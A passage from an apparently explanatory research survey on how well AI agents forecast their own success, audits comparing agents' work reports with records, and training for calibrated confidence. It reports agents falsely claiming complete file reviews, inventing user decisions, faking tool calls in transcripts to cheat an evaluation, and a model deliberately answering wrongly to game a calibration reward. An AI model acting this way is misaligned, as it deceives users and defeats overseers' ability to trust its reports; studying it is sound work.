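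The results varied a lot between tasks. Claude Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for classifying toxic comments but 0.39 for dog breeds, and Astra's ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. The researchers ran each change only once, so random variation in training limits the R² that any forecaster could reach by an unknown amount. The programs were small enough to train within 15 minutes, and the models might be better or worse at forecasting large training runs.

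### Forecasting the rest of a training run

An automated researcher can also start an experiment and use the early results to decide whether to continue. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested this skill on 682 real training runs from public records. Its benchmark, Tea Leaves, gives a model the first 20% of a run, along with the run's settings, a description and parts of the code, and the model forecasts the rest of the curve at eight points. Because other people carried out the runs, the benchmark tests a model's knowledge of how training works, not its self-knowledge.

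The simplest forecast is that the curve will stay at its last observed value. For each run, Zhao and colleagues divide a model's average error by the average error of this simple forecast. They then combine the ratios with a geometric mean, *R*, that gives equal weight to each group of runs. The skill score is

$$S = 1 - R$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, and repeating the last value scores 0. A score of 0.66 means the model's typical error is 34% of the error from repeating the last value, and a negative score means the model did worse than repeating the last value.

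| Skill score | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss curves (pretraining and fine-tuning) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reward curves (reinforcement learning) | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Runs uploaded by community members | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

Loss, the error that training tries to reduce, usually falls along a smooth curve. A curve fitter that uses only the numbers therefore does almost as well as the best language models. Rewards in reinforcement learning are much noisier, and the models' knowledge of training gave them a clear advantage there. A third of Claude Opus 5's lead over the best curve fitter came from reading the settings, description and code. Gemini 3.1 Pro lacked the advantage on rewards, scoring −0.15 on those curves even though it matched GPT-5.6 Sol on fine-tuning. Community runs were harder for every method to predict, mainly because their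 logs contained fewer measurements.

Knowledge of a run's settings can turn an underestimate into an overestimate. On a group of fine-tuning runs that went through the same data several times, Claude Opus 5 forecast 0.67 times the actual fall in loss when it saw only the loss curve. When it could also read the settings, including the number of passes, its median forecast was 2.71 times the actual fall. Nearly all of its explanations now mentioned memorization or overfitting, a real effect of repeated training that the model greatly overestimated. Zhao and colleagues point out that they would have to remove the number of passes from the prompt to confirm that it caused the error.

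In another case, the extra information helped the models. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, some with a code change that took effect only after the part of the loss curve shown to the forecasters, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. After reading a description of the change, both forecasters correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Sol also forecast that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116.

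No method reliably predicted failed training runs from these curves. At 2% of the planned budget before a failure, the language models separated failing from healthy runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73. At 10% before, the AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.67. Lin and colleagues' agents also warned late, when most of the budget was gone.

### Progress that comes in jumps

Zhao and colleagues then applied the same method to AI agents doing research. Such an agent repeatedly changes a program, scores it and keeps the best version. Its progress curve shows the best score so far, so it never falls. These curves have long flat stretches and occasional jumps.

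For a single agent's run, no forecaster did better than repeating the last value. Across 47 test tasks from eight public collections, the skill scores were −0.11 for GPT-5.6 Sol, −0.05 for Claude Opus 5 (on 46 tasks) and −0.08 for a curve fitter. All three intervals included zero. Giving Sol the task description and other context raised its error by 27%.

Earlier points on a falling loss curve help predict later ones because each training step continues from the last. A research agent's next jump depends on an idea it may not have had yet, and a flat stretch looks the same whether a breakthrough will come on the next attempt or never. Zhao and colleagues also judge the forecasts by absolute error, which favors a forecast of "no change" just as it favors a forecast of 0% for a task with a 35% chance of success. If an agent has a 30% chance of gaining 10 points and otherwise gains nothing,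 a forecast of no change has an expected error of 3 points, compared with 4.2 for a forecast of the average gain.

The language models usually forecast further improvement, even when there was none. In about a hundred cases, the agent's best score never rose again after the last point the forecaster was shown. In its answers for these cases, Sol forecast a gain of more than 1% of the score's earlier scale 81% of the time, Claude Opus 5 85% and Claude Haiku 4.5 68%. The curve fitter did so 25% of the time.

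Zhao and colleagues selected these cases because the agents' results did not change, so the percentages do not show how often forecasts of progress are wrong in general. Any forecaster who expects some agents to improve will be wrong about some that do not. But the curve fitter, given the same curves, predicted gains much less often. The skill scores leave these cases out because repeating the last value gives an error of zero, and the ratio would require dividing by it. If a measure that could handle zeros included them, the language models would look worse compared with that simple forecast.

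Forecasts became useful when the models could see many agents working on the same task. From the first 20% of all the runs, Sol and Claude Opus 5 forecast the median final score with skill scores of 0.33 and 0.34, no better than a simple statistical method at 0.33. They were better at ranking tasks by how much improvement was still to come. Their rankings correlated with the actual rankings at 0.72 and 0.69, compared with 0.54 for the best other method. Sol's correlation was 0.42 when it saw two runs per task and 0.63 when it saw eight. Different agents' scores jump at different times, so the median of many runs changes more smoothly than any single run. A lab could use such forecasts to decide which tasks to assign more agents to, but not to predict which agent is about to succeed.

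### What decides the direction of the error

Whether an agent's forecasts are too optimistic or too pessimistic depends first on which quantity researchers ask about. In the preliminary ProgramBench study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated both how long their work would take and how well they had done it. An agent can therefore be pessimistic about its speed and optimistic about its quality on the same task, so a rule that makes all its forecasts less optimistic would improve the quality forecast but worsen the time forecast.

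The range of true outcomes matters because forecasts often vary less than outcomes do. This is also a common explanation of the hard-easy effect in forecasts of success. In Garikaparthi's results, OLMo3-7B's estimates were 1.79 times the actual time on easy tasks and 0.39 times on very hard ones. A benchmark of only easy tasks would have shown the model overestimating its time, while one of only very hard tasks would have shown the planning fallacy. Similarly, GPT-5.5 usually forecast about an hour and a half on tasks that took it 17.5 minutes on average. If the tasks had taken three hours, the same forecasts would have been too low.

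Limits on the outcome also make errors one-sided. A research agent's best score cannot fall, so when it stays level, every wrong forecast is too high. The scores in Bansal and colleagues' study could rise or fall, and half of the changes were meant to lower them, so forecasts could be too high or too low. Forecasts of progress are therefore most likely to be too high when scores often stay the same and cannot fall.

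The selection of cases can also create a bias. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models when particular scientific advances by other people would become public. All six gave dates that were too late on average, by 5 months for Llama 3.3 up to 36 months for GPT-4o. This could happen without undue pessimism about science, because the models were tested only on dates for advances that had appeared by March 2026. A forecaster who reasonably allowed for some of them to take until 2028 would also have been late on average.

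## Audits that compare agents' reports with records of their work

Outside experiments, the recorded outcome of a forecast often comes from the agent's own report. Several teams audited such reports in 2026.

An auditor can compare an agent's report with the transcript of its actions, or with the final state of the files, database or website it was supposed to change. The two methods catch different errors. If a website displays "Saved" without saving anything and the agent repeats the message, its report matches the transcript, and the auditor has to check the website's database to find the failure. An auditor who checks only whether the final code works will miss an agent's false claim to have tested it, which can be found by reading the transcript.

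The audits found three kinds of error:

- **Claiming an action that the agent did not take.** Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes an agent that had to interview a user about design decisions. Its question tool had broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up the user's choices, saved them in a file for other agents to follow, and presented them to the user as decisions.
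- **Claiming completion of unfinished work.** Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that had to add a dropdown menu to a web page. It changed one form and reported that all changes were in place, but other controls on the page still used plain text boxes.
- **Inferring success from a partial check.** In another of their cases, a plugin had been hanging at startup. The agent tested it with a stand-in for the real program, which took 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would now start normally. It hung again on the user's next attempt.

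A program can often detect the first error by searching the transcript for the action. Detecting the other two requires judging what the user asked for and how much a check proves.

### Whether agents read the files they review

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured the first error with OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. The agents had to audit a billing service for security problems (100 files), review an infrastructure configuration (100), decide whether a payments service was ready for release (221), vet a collection of mathematical proofs (240), and plan a software team's next work period from its backlog (519). For each task, they wrote a one-page brief and stated how they had scoped the review. Nothing obstructed the work, and the largest set of files filled only 76% of the smallest context window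 among the proprietary models.

The researchers ran eight proprietary models in their developers' own command-line tools and four open-weight models in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. This left 1,140 runs.

To measure coverage, a program looked for lines that appear in only one file. A file counted as "touched" if at least one of its unique lines appeared in a tool result that the agent or one of its subagents received. This test is lenient, and 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read fewer than half of the lines.

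Even by this standard, 774 runs (67.9%) were incomplete. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the final message and saved brief from each incomplete run with the list of untouched files. The agent disclosed the gap in 152 runs, did not mention it in 213, and falsely claimed a complete review in 409. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups, 80.4% of the incomplete runs, misleading.

| Model (100 runs each, except Gemini) | Touched every file | Disclosed the gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a complete review | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
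|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
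| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |

Models misled users in different ways. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually didn't mention the work it had skipped, while Claude Opus 5 either disclosed skipped work or falsely claimed to have done it. In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proof files and reported that it had read all 240 in full. GPT-5.6 Terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. Agents can also report skipped work well, as Claude Opus 5 did in one proof review when it wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named the largest group it had not read.

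Users have to decide whether to believe an agent's claim of a complete review without knowing which runs are incomplete. Only 366 runs touched every file, so at most 366 such claims were true, while 409 were false. At least 53% of these claims were therefore wrong.

### What the unread files contained

To test whether the skipped files mattered, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four serious defects in each task, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents that touched every file missed 32% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%. Agents that disclosed a gap missed 77%, but their users knew the review was partial. These figures pool all the tasks, so part of the difference may come from which tasks agents left incomplete.

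Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and 2% of the time when they had not. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof to sign off, some runs read the faulty step, restated it in its correct textbook form, and then certified the proof, reporting that they had checked every line. The researchers suggest that the model recognized a familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file. A second copy of the model would probably do the same.

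### Whether subagents help

An agent can split a long review among subagents, giving each some of the files. Smyth and colleagues tested this with 1,200 further runs on six Claude and GPT models, instructing the agent to use subagents in half the runs and not to use them in the other half.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
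| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading share of all runs | 46% | 31% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty, because a larger share of incomplete runs had misleading reports. But the last row matters more to someone who receives the reports, and it shows that misleading reports became a third less common overall. The remaining incomplete runs also differ from the original ones. An agent may find it harder to notice that it missed five files out of 500 than that it skipped half of them.

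The high rates in OverclaimBench partly reflect its design. The researchers chose large collections of files because smaller ones did not reliably produce overclaiming, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews rather than to agents' work in general.

### Reports in real coding sessions

Yang and colleagues estimated how common false reports are in ordinary use. They drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to share. They took one report from each session that contained any and excluded reports that were not about work or that they could not classify, which left 435. One researcher compared every report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the judgments. They counted a claim as unfaithful if it contradicted the records or went beyond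 what the records established, but not solely because a test was absent.

Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The researchers left a claim unresolved when the evidence was missing, so the true share may be higher.

In one of their cases, an agent did substantial real work but still gave a false report. A user had asked it to resolve conflicts in a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." The user then noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent pushed again under the expected branch name, but nothing changed. It eventually discovered that it had been pushing to the project's main repository, while the pull request was tracking the contributor's copy. Both the tests and the push had succeeded, so an automatic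 check of either would have recorded a success.

Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 110 of them, the agent had overstated how complete the work was. In 71, the work failed under a condition the agent had promised to handle, and in 56, the agent had treated an intermediate result as proof that something worked. Only 13 misreported what the agent had done. This method probably undercounts false claims about agents' actions, because users can spot a broken feature more easily than a skipped file.

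Correcting these reports took users an average of 4.3 further turns. The agents' recorded working time averaged 12.7 minutes, with a median of 5.6.

### Why the rates differ so much

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed a much larger collection of 20,574 sessions, including SWE-chat. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. In 22.6% of the 16,118 episodes, or about 3,640, an agent had misreported its own work. These episodes occurred in at most 18% of sessions, since one session can contain several. The count excludes false reports that nobody noticed.

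False reports made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, while complaints of all kinds became less frequent per user message. The rise is weak evidence that agents' reports became less honest, because it was not statistically significant within either group of tools that Tang and colleagues compared (code editors and command-line agents). Sessions with command-line agents became more common in the later months, and false reports make up a larger share of complaints about those agents (26.7%, against 20.4% for editors), so the change in tools may account for much of the trend.

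Transluce, a research lab that studies AI behavior, also used SWE-chat but found "severe" overselling in only 1.8% of 4,788 sessions. Overselling was severe if the false claim was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. Each severe verdict also had to withstand counterarguments from a second model. Transluce counted it as overselling, but not as severe, when an agent listed a menu link as "verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent could not see it. In 3,627 of Transluce's internal sessions, the severe rate was 0.1%.

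The figures of 37% and 1.8% are therefore compatible. The 37% figure helps a developer decide whether to believe every sentence of a report, and the 1.8% figure is more useful to one worried about disasters. For scoring forecasts, the 37% figure is more relevant, because even an innocent error about whether the work is finished puts a wrong outcome in the record. But it is still too broad, since many unfaithful claims concern details, such as the number of files, that do not change whether the task succeeded.

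### Websites and simulated homes

Audits of the final state can catch failures that left no sign in the agent's transcript. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 519 tasks on copies of seven websites. Each agent did every task once on the normal site and once on a site altered to cause problems, such as a request failing temporarily or the server reporting a change it had not made. A competent user could detect and work around every alteration. The researchers scored each run by checking the data stored on the site.

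An agent ends a run with a completion action, a command that declares the run finished. Among the six agents that read web pages as text, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini ended 99% to 100% of their altered runs this way, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Because these four agents almost always used the completion action, the failure rates for those runs are nearly the same as their overall failure rates, and a user could learn almost nothing from the action about whether the task had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in only about 65% of altered runs, but 55% and 58% of those runs had also failed.

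A completion action is weaker evidence of overclaiming than a written report, because an agent can use it without claiming success. Yin and colleagues therefore searched the agents' final reasoning for words such as "saved" or "submitted". In 34% to 77% of the failures they classified for each text-based agent, the final reasoning contained such a word but the required change was missing. These figures are approximate because a keyword search can match a sentence such as "the form was not submitted".

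Agents failed especially often when the website gave false confirmations. These appeared in 504 of the text-based agents' altered runs, and 70% of those runs failed. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message and finished without checking the order's status, although reloading the order would have exposed the problem. Real websites rarely produce so many misleading messages, so these failure rates do not apply to normal browsing. On the unaltered sites, the same four agents failed between 28% and 67% of the tasks.

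Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, tested 20 models in simulated homes on 1,000 tasks, such as finding an object or checking whether a lamp is on. The agent saw only images from its own viewpoint and received no message about whether an action had worked. It had to end with a report, which a program compared with the true state of the home. GPT-5.4 gave a false report in 54.0% of episodes, Claude Sonnet 4 (a model from 2025) in 69.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.6%.

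Across the ten models analyzed in detail, 65% to 88% of false reports of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress toward the goal. The agent might have misjudged the scene or simply used the report to end the episode, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

Some models failed to report tasks they had completed. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes, but in 201 of them it continued until it ran out of steps and never reported success. Judging this model by its reports would therefore understate its ability. Telling agents when an object was out of reach or their path was blocked reduced Claude Sonnet 4's false reports by 23 points, but its rate of correctly completed and reported tasks rose by only 0.9 points. Episodes with no report replaced some of those with false reports.

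### Optimism without measurement

Research agents have to decide during a project whether an approach is working, and transcripts can show what they based that decision on. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) had agents try to improve on the methods of five published machine-learning papers. The main agent, which used GPT-5, beat the baseline it was given in only one of its 15 runs.

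In an additional run, the researchers gave the agent a description of the published solution to a reinforcement-learning task, which required a model that generates synthetic experience to train on. The generator never produced anything, and the log showed an empty store of synthetic data at every checkpoint. The agent still wrote "Returns should improve substantially" when returns, the rewards its system collected, were near zero. Later it described its pipeline as in a "strong state" when the average return was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline. It made each statement after a code change or job launch, without first running a basic check or reproducing the baseline.

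The agent's own logs contained the evidence it needed to correct these forecasts. In another run, Claude Opus 4.5 checked a training log at least six times over eight hours. It noticed that the log had stopped updating, attributed this to delayed output and kept waiting. The training had crashed, but the process still existed and the processor was still busy, so the signs the agent relied on looked normal.

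Garikaparthi and colleagues chose these examples after reading the transcripts, so the examples show how unmeasured optimism can persist but not how often it does. The researchers report seeing subtler versions in many runs. They did not ask the agents for probabilities, so a statement such as "returns should improve" cannot be scored for calibration.

### Evidence from developers and METR

Developers have also found overclaiming in their own models. Smyth and colleagues cite several 2026 system cards, in which companies describe how they tested a model. Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims", and in the card for Claude Opus 5 the company acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in coding traffic. METR, which evaluates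 AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reported in May 2026 that models overclaim, that they cheated more on its hardest tasks, and that some fabricated accomplishments.

Transcript audits can fail because agents can fake parts of their transcripts. METR later investigated an incident in which agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on an evaluation. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried out ways to tamper with the transcripts. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. An audit that relied on those 96 would count invented actions as real.

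### Intent, sampling and errors by the judge

A false report does not show why the agent made it. The agent may have lost track of its work, repeated a typical closing phrase, or learned in training that confident reports earn higher scores. Smyth and colleagues deliberately define overclaiming without reference to intent. Transluce's judge also checks whether an agent's written reasoning contradicts its message to the user. Such a contradiction is evidence that the agent had the correct information, but its absence doesn't rule out deception.

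The rates also depend on who shares their sessions. SWE-chat contains public projects by developers who chose to install a logging tool, and developers who abandon a failed session may never upload it. Rates could be higher or lower for company code, less experienced users and other kinds of work. The rate was 1.8% in SWE-chat and 0.1% in Transluce's own sessions, which suggests that the setting matters a great deal, although the models and tasks also differed.

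Most of the large audits depend on a language model as judge, which sometimes reports problems that aren't there and misses real ones. Tang and colleagues' first pass produced 29,896 episodes, and a second pass rejected 46% of them as unsupported. People who reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes accepted 93%. Missed problems are harder to count. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra whether it could find any unfaithful claims in a report, the model found 60% of those in their annotations. A version with detailed instructions based on their list of error types found 87%. They acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with this detector, in which case both figures would be too high.

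Smyth and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 judge every incomplete run eight times, and it gave the same verdict all eight times in 91% of cases. This consistency rules out random variation as the source of their result, but not mistakes that the judge makes every time. Their measure of which files an agent touched is more reliable because it doesn't involve a model.

### How a false report becomes a false success

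Suppose an agent forecasts whether it will complete a review, and its harness later determines the outcome from the agent's report, recording a failure if the agent discloses a gap and a success otherwise. In OverclaimBench, the harness would record successes in 988 of 1,140 runs (87%), although agents touched every file in only 32%. It would count 80.4% of the incomplete runs as successes because their reports were misleading. An agent that forecast an 87% chance of completing each review would therefore appear perfectly calibrated while being 55 points too confident.

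The same rule can also reverse a comparison between models. Claude Opus 5 touched every file in 39 of its 100 runs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 22. Judged by their reports, Opus would have 75 successes and Luna 97, because Opus disclosed its gaps more often. Anyone who used those success counts to choose a model, or to decide how much to trust its next forecast, would prefer Luna even though it completed fewer reviews.

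## Experiments that train or adjust models to forecast better

An agent trained on false successes like these would learn to overestimate its chance of success. Training can also cause overconfidence when the recorded outcomes are correct, because it usually rewards success and does not reward admitting doubt. Researchers have tried to fix this by correcting forecasts after a model makes them and by changing what the training rewards.

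### How training produces overconfidence

Many language models learn to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and training makes attempts like the correct ones more likely. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that this reward doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from a well-founded answer, or "I don't know" from a mistake. A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gets more reward on average by guessing than by admitting it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about benchmarks. Most benchmarks give no credit for expressing doubt, so developers who aim for high scores end up with models that guess.

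Human feedback also pushes models toward confident answers. According to the survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, and reward models trained on their ratings learn to score such answers higher.

Damani and colleagues cite Choshen and colleagues' 2019 work on machine translation and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as early evidence that reinforcement learning damages calibration. Those systems are now outdated, but newer experiments have found a similar effect.

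Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Rewarding it only for correct answers raised its accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because its accuracy moved closer to its very high confidence. The trained model stated 90% to 100% confidence for almost every answer, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). On six other question sets, accuracy hardly changed and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

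In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that training Qwen3-8B on mathematics raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Over five benchmarks, the ECE of its stated confidence fell from 0.435 to 0.372 because accuracy rose by 11 points, but the AUROC also fell, from 0.609 to 0.532. Rewarding only correctness therefore doesn't always widen the average gap between confidence and accuracy, but in both experiments the model's stated confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

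### Correcting forecasts with Platt scaling

The cheapest remedy leaves the model alone and corrects its forecasts afterwards. Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for an older kind of classifier, passes each stated forecast *f* through an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{corrected forecast} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a f + b)}}$$

The numbers *a* and *b* come from earlier forecasts with known outcomes. Suppose an agent has forecast a 90% chance of success for each of 100 tasks, of which 50 succeeded, and 60% for each of another 100, of which 20 succeeded. The curve that fits these results has *a* = 4.62 and *b* = −4.16, and it turns 90% into 50% and 60% into 20%. If the agent forecasts 75% for its next task, the curve gives 33%.

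On the 200 tasks, the correction removes the 40-point overconfidence and improves the Brier score from 0.365 to 0.205. The AUROC stays at 0.66 because the curve always rises when *a* is positive, which keeps the forecasts in the same order. Someone using the forecasts to choose between two plans would therefore make the same choice as before.

The correction also assumes that tasks with a given forecast will succeed as often as they did in the past. Suppose the agent moves to an unfamiliar codebase, where tasks it forecasts at 90% succeed 20% of the time and those it forecasts at 60% succeed 5% of the time. The curve would still correct the 90% forecasts to 50% and the 60% forecasts to 20%. With equal numbers of each, the average corrected forecast would be 35%, but only 12.5% of the tasks would succeed. A change only in the proportion of 90% and 60% forecasts would not cause this error,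 because the curve would still give the right success rate for each.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, tested temperature scaling, a relative of Platt scaling with one adjustable number. They applied it to the average probability that an agent's model gave to the tokens in the agent's last step. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it reduced the ECE from 0.424 to 0.139, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.614 to 0.610.

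Temperature scaling helped much less on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions, most of which the agent got wrong. The ECE fell only from 0.686 to 0.436. In its usual form, temperature scaling can pull a high forecast down toward 50% but never below it, which may explain why the error stayed so large on questions the agent rarely got right. Platt scaling has a second adjustable number, so it can lower those forecasts below 50%.

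### Predicting success from the whole run

Platt scaling cannot improve the ranking because its only input is the stated forecast. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, a method from Zhang and colleagues, uses the same kind of curve to convert a weighted sum of 48 features of an agent's finished run into a probability. Most of the features come from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. They describe how those probabilities changed between steps, how much they varied within a step, and what they were like in the first and last steps. Five more describe the shape of the run, such as the number of steps and their length.

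The researchers tried the method on eight benchmarks, most with 500 tasks. The table shows results on three of them for a version of the method that drops the least useful features.

| | Stated confidence: ECE | Stated confidence: AUROC | Holistic Trajectory Calibration: ECE | Holistic Trajectory Calibration: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.068 | 0.752 |
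| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.102 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.656 | 0.614 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

The ranking improved on all three, though only slightly on HLE. The method's very low ECE on HLE mostly reflects a correct estimate of how rarely the agent succeeds.

When Zhang and colleagues pooled seven benchmarks, the AUROC rose to 0.843, higher than on any single benchmark. Some of that must come from recognizing which benchmark a run belongs to, since the benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty. The five features of a run's shape reached 0.783 by themselves, without any information about the model's confidence.

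A version of the method fitted to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, ranked runs on HLE as well as a version fitted to HLE itself (AUROC 0.645 against 0.644), so the signs of a shaky run were still informative. But the MMLU-Pro version greatly overestimated the chance of success on HLE, with an ECE of 0.504 compared with 0.031. Moving the method between more similar benchmarks, such as SimpleQA and HotpotQA, caused no loss in performance.

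Fitting the method to more varied tasks improved calibration. Zhang and colleagues fitted it to the seven benchmarks combined and tested it on GAIA, a held-out set of 165 tasks for general assistants. The ECE was 0.118, slightly better than the 0.142 from fitting to GAIA itself, probably because 165 tasks is a small set to fit to. The ranking was worse, with an AUROC of 0.647 compared with 0.686.

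The method works only on finished runs, so it can help people decide whether to accept work but not whether to start it. It also needs the probability of every token, which limited the tests to models that provide those probabilities.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

The alternative is to make good forecasting part of what a model learns. The model states a probability *c* that it will succeed, and training rewards it with

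$$1 - (c - Y)^2$$

where *Y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This is 1 minus the Brier penalty for a single forecast. By the earlier formula for the expected penalty, a model whose true probability of success is *p* earns 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)² on average, which is highest when *c* equals *p*. At a true probability of 35%, a model that states 35% earns 0.77 on average. One that states 73% earns 0.63, and one that states 0% earns 0.65.

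A model can exploit this reward when it also controls whether it succeeds. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a 0% chance of being correct, it earns the maximum reward of 1 every time. Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model that had already learned to answer HotpotQA questions. The model's accuracy fell to zero, while its Brier score and ECE became perfect.

Their own method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), adds a point for a correct answer:

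$$Y - (c - Y)^2$$

The extra point doesn't depend on *c*, so stating the true probability is still best. A model that does so earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36, one with a 35% chance earns 0.12, and a deliberately wrong answer earns nothing. Under this reward, the model never gains by choosing a worse answer to make its forecast safer.

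This argument depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but its penalties are unbounded. If it replaces the Brier penalty, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns more reward on average than an honest attempt, unless the attempt has at least about a 65% chance of success. Damani and colleagues confirmed the problem on a toy task, predicting draws from an unknown distribution. The model trained with the logarithmic score almost always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence. The model trained with RLCR's reward continued to make real attempts and was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic score did not do this, but it was slightly less accurate and less well calibrated.

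For the main experiment, the researchers used 20,000 HotpotQA questions and removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer from two-thirds of them, so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. The model reasoned, answered, analyzed what could be wrong, and stated its confidence. A program marked an answer correct if it exactly matched the reference.

| | Before training | Rewarding correctness only | Correctness only, plus a separate classifier | RLCR |
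|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA: ECE | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Six other question sets: accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six other question sets: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Six other question sets: ECE | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

The classifier was a second model of the same size that learned to predict whether the first model's answers were correct. It did almost as well as RLCR on HotpotQA but ranked answers to the other questions less well. The reward mattered much more than the written analysis. Asking the correctness-only model to analyze its doubts before stating a confidence lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

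RLCR's ECE of 0.21 on other kinds of question is still large. The gains were also smaller on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, where RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23, compared with 0.36 for the correctness reward, and its AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.53. An average over several question sets can also include sets where a model looks well calibrated by luck. The correctness-only model stated 85% to 100% confidence on every set, so it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where it was right about 90% of the time.

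### Whether calibration costs accuracy

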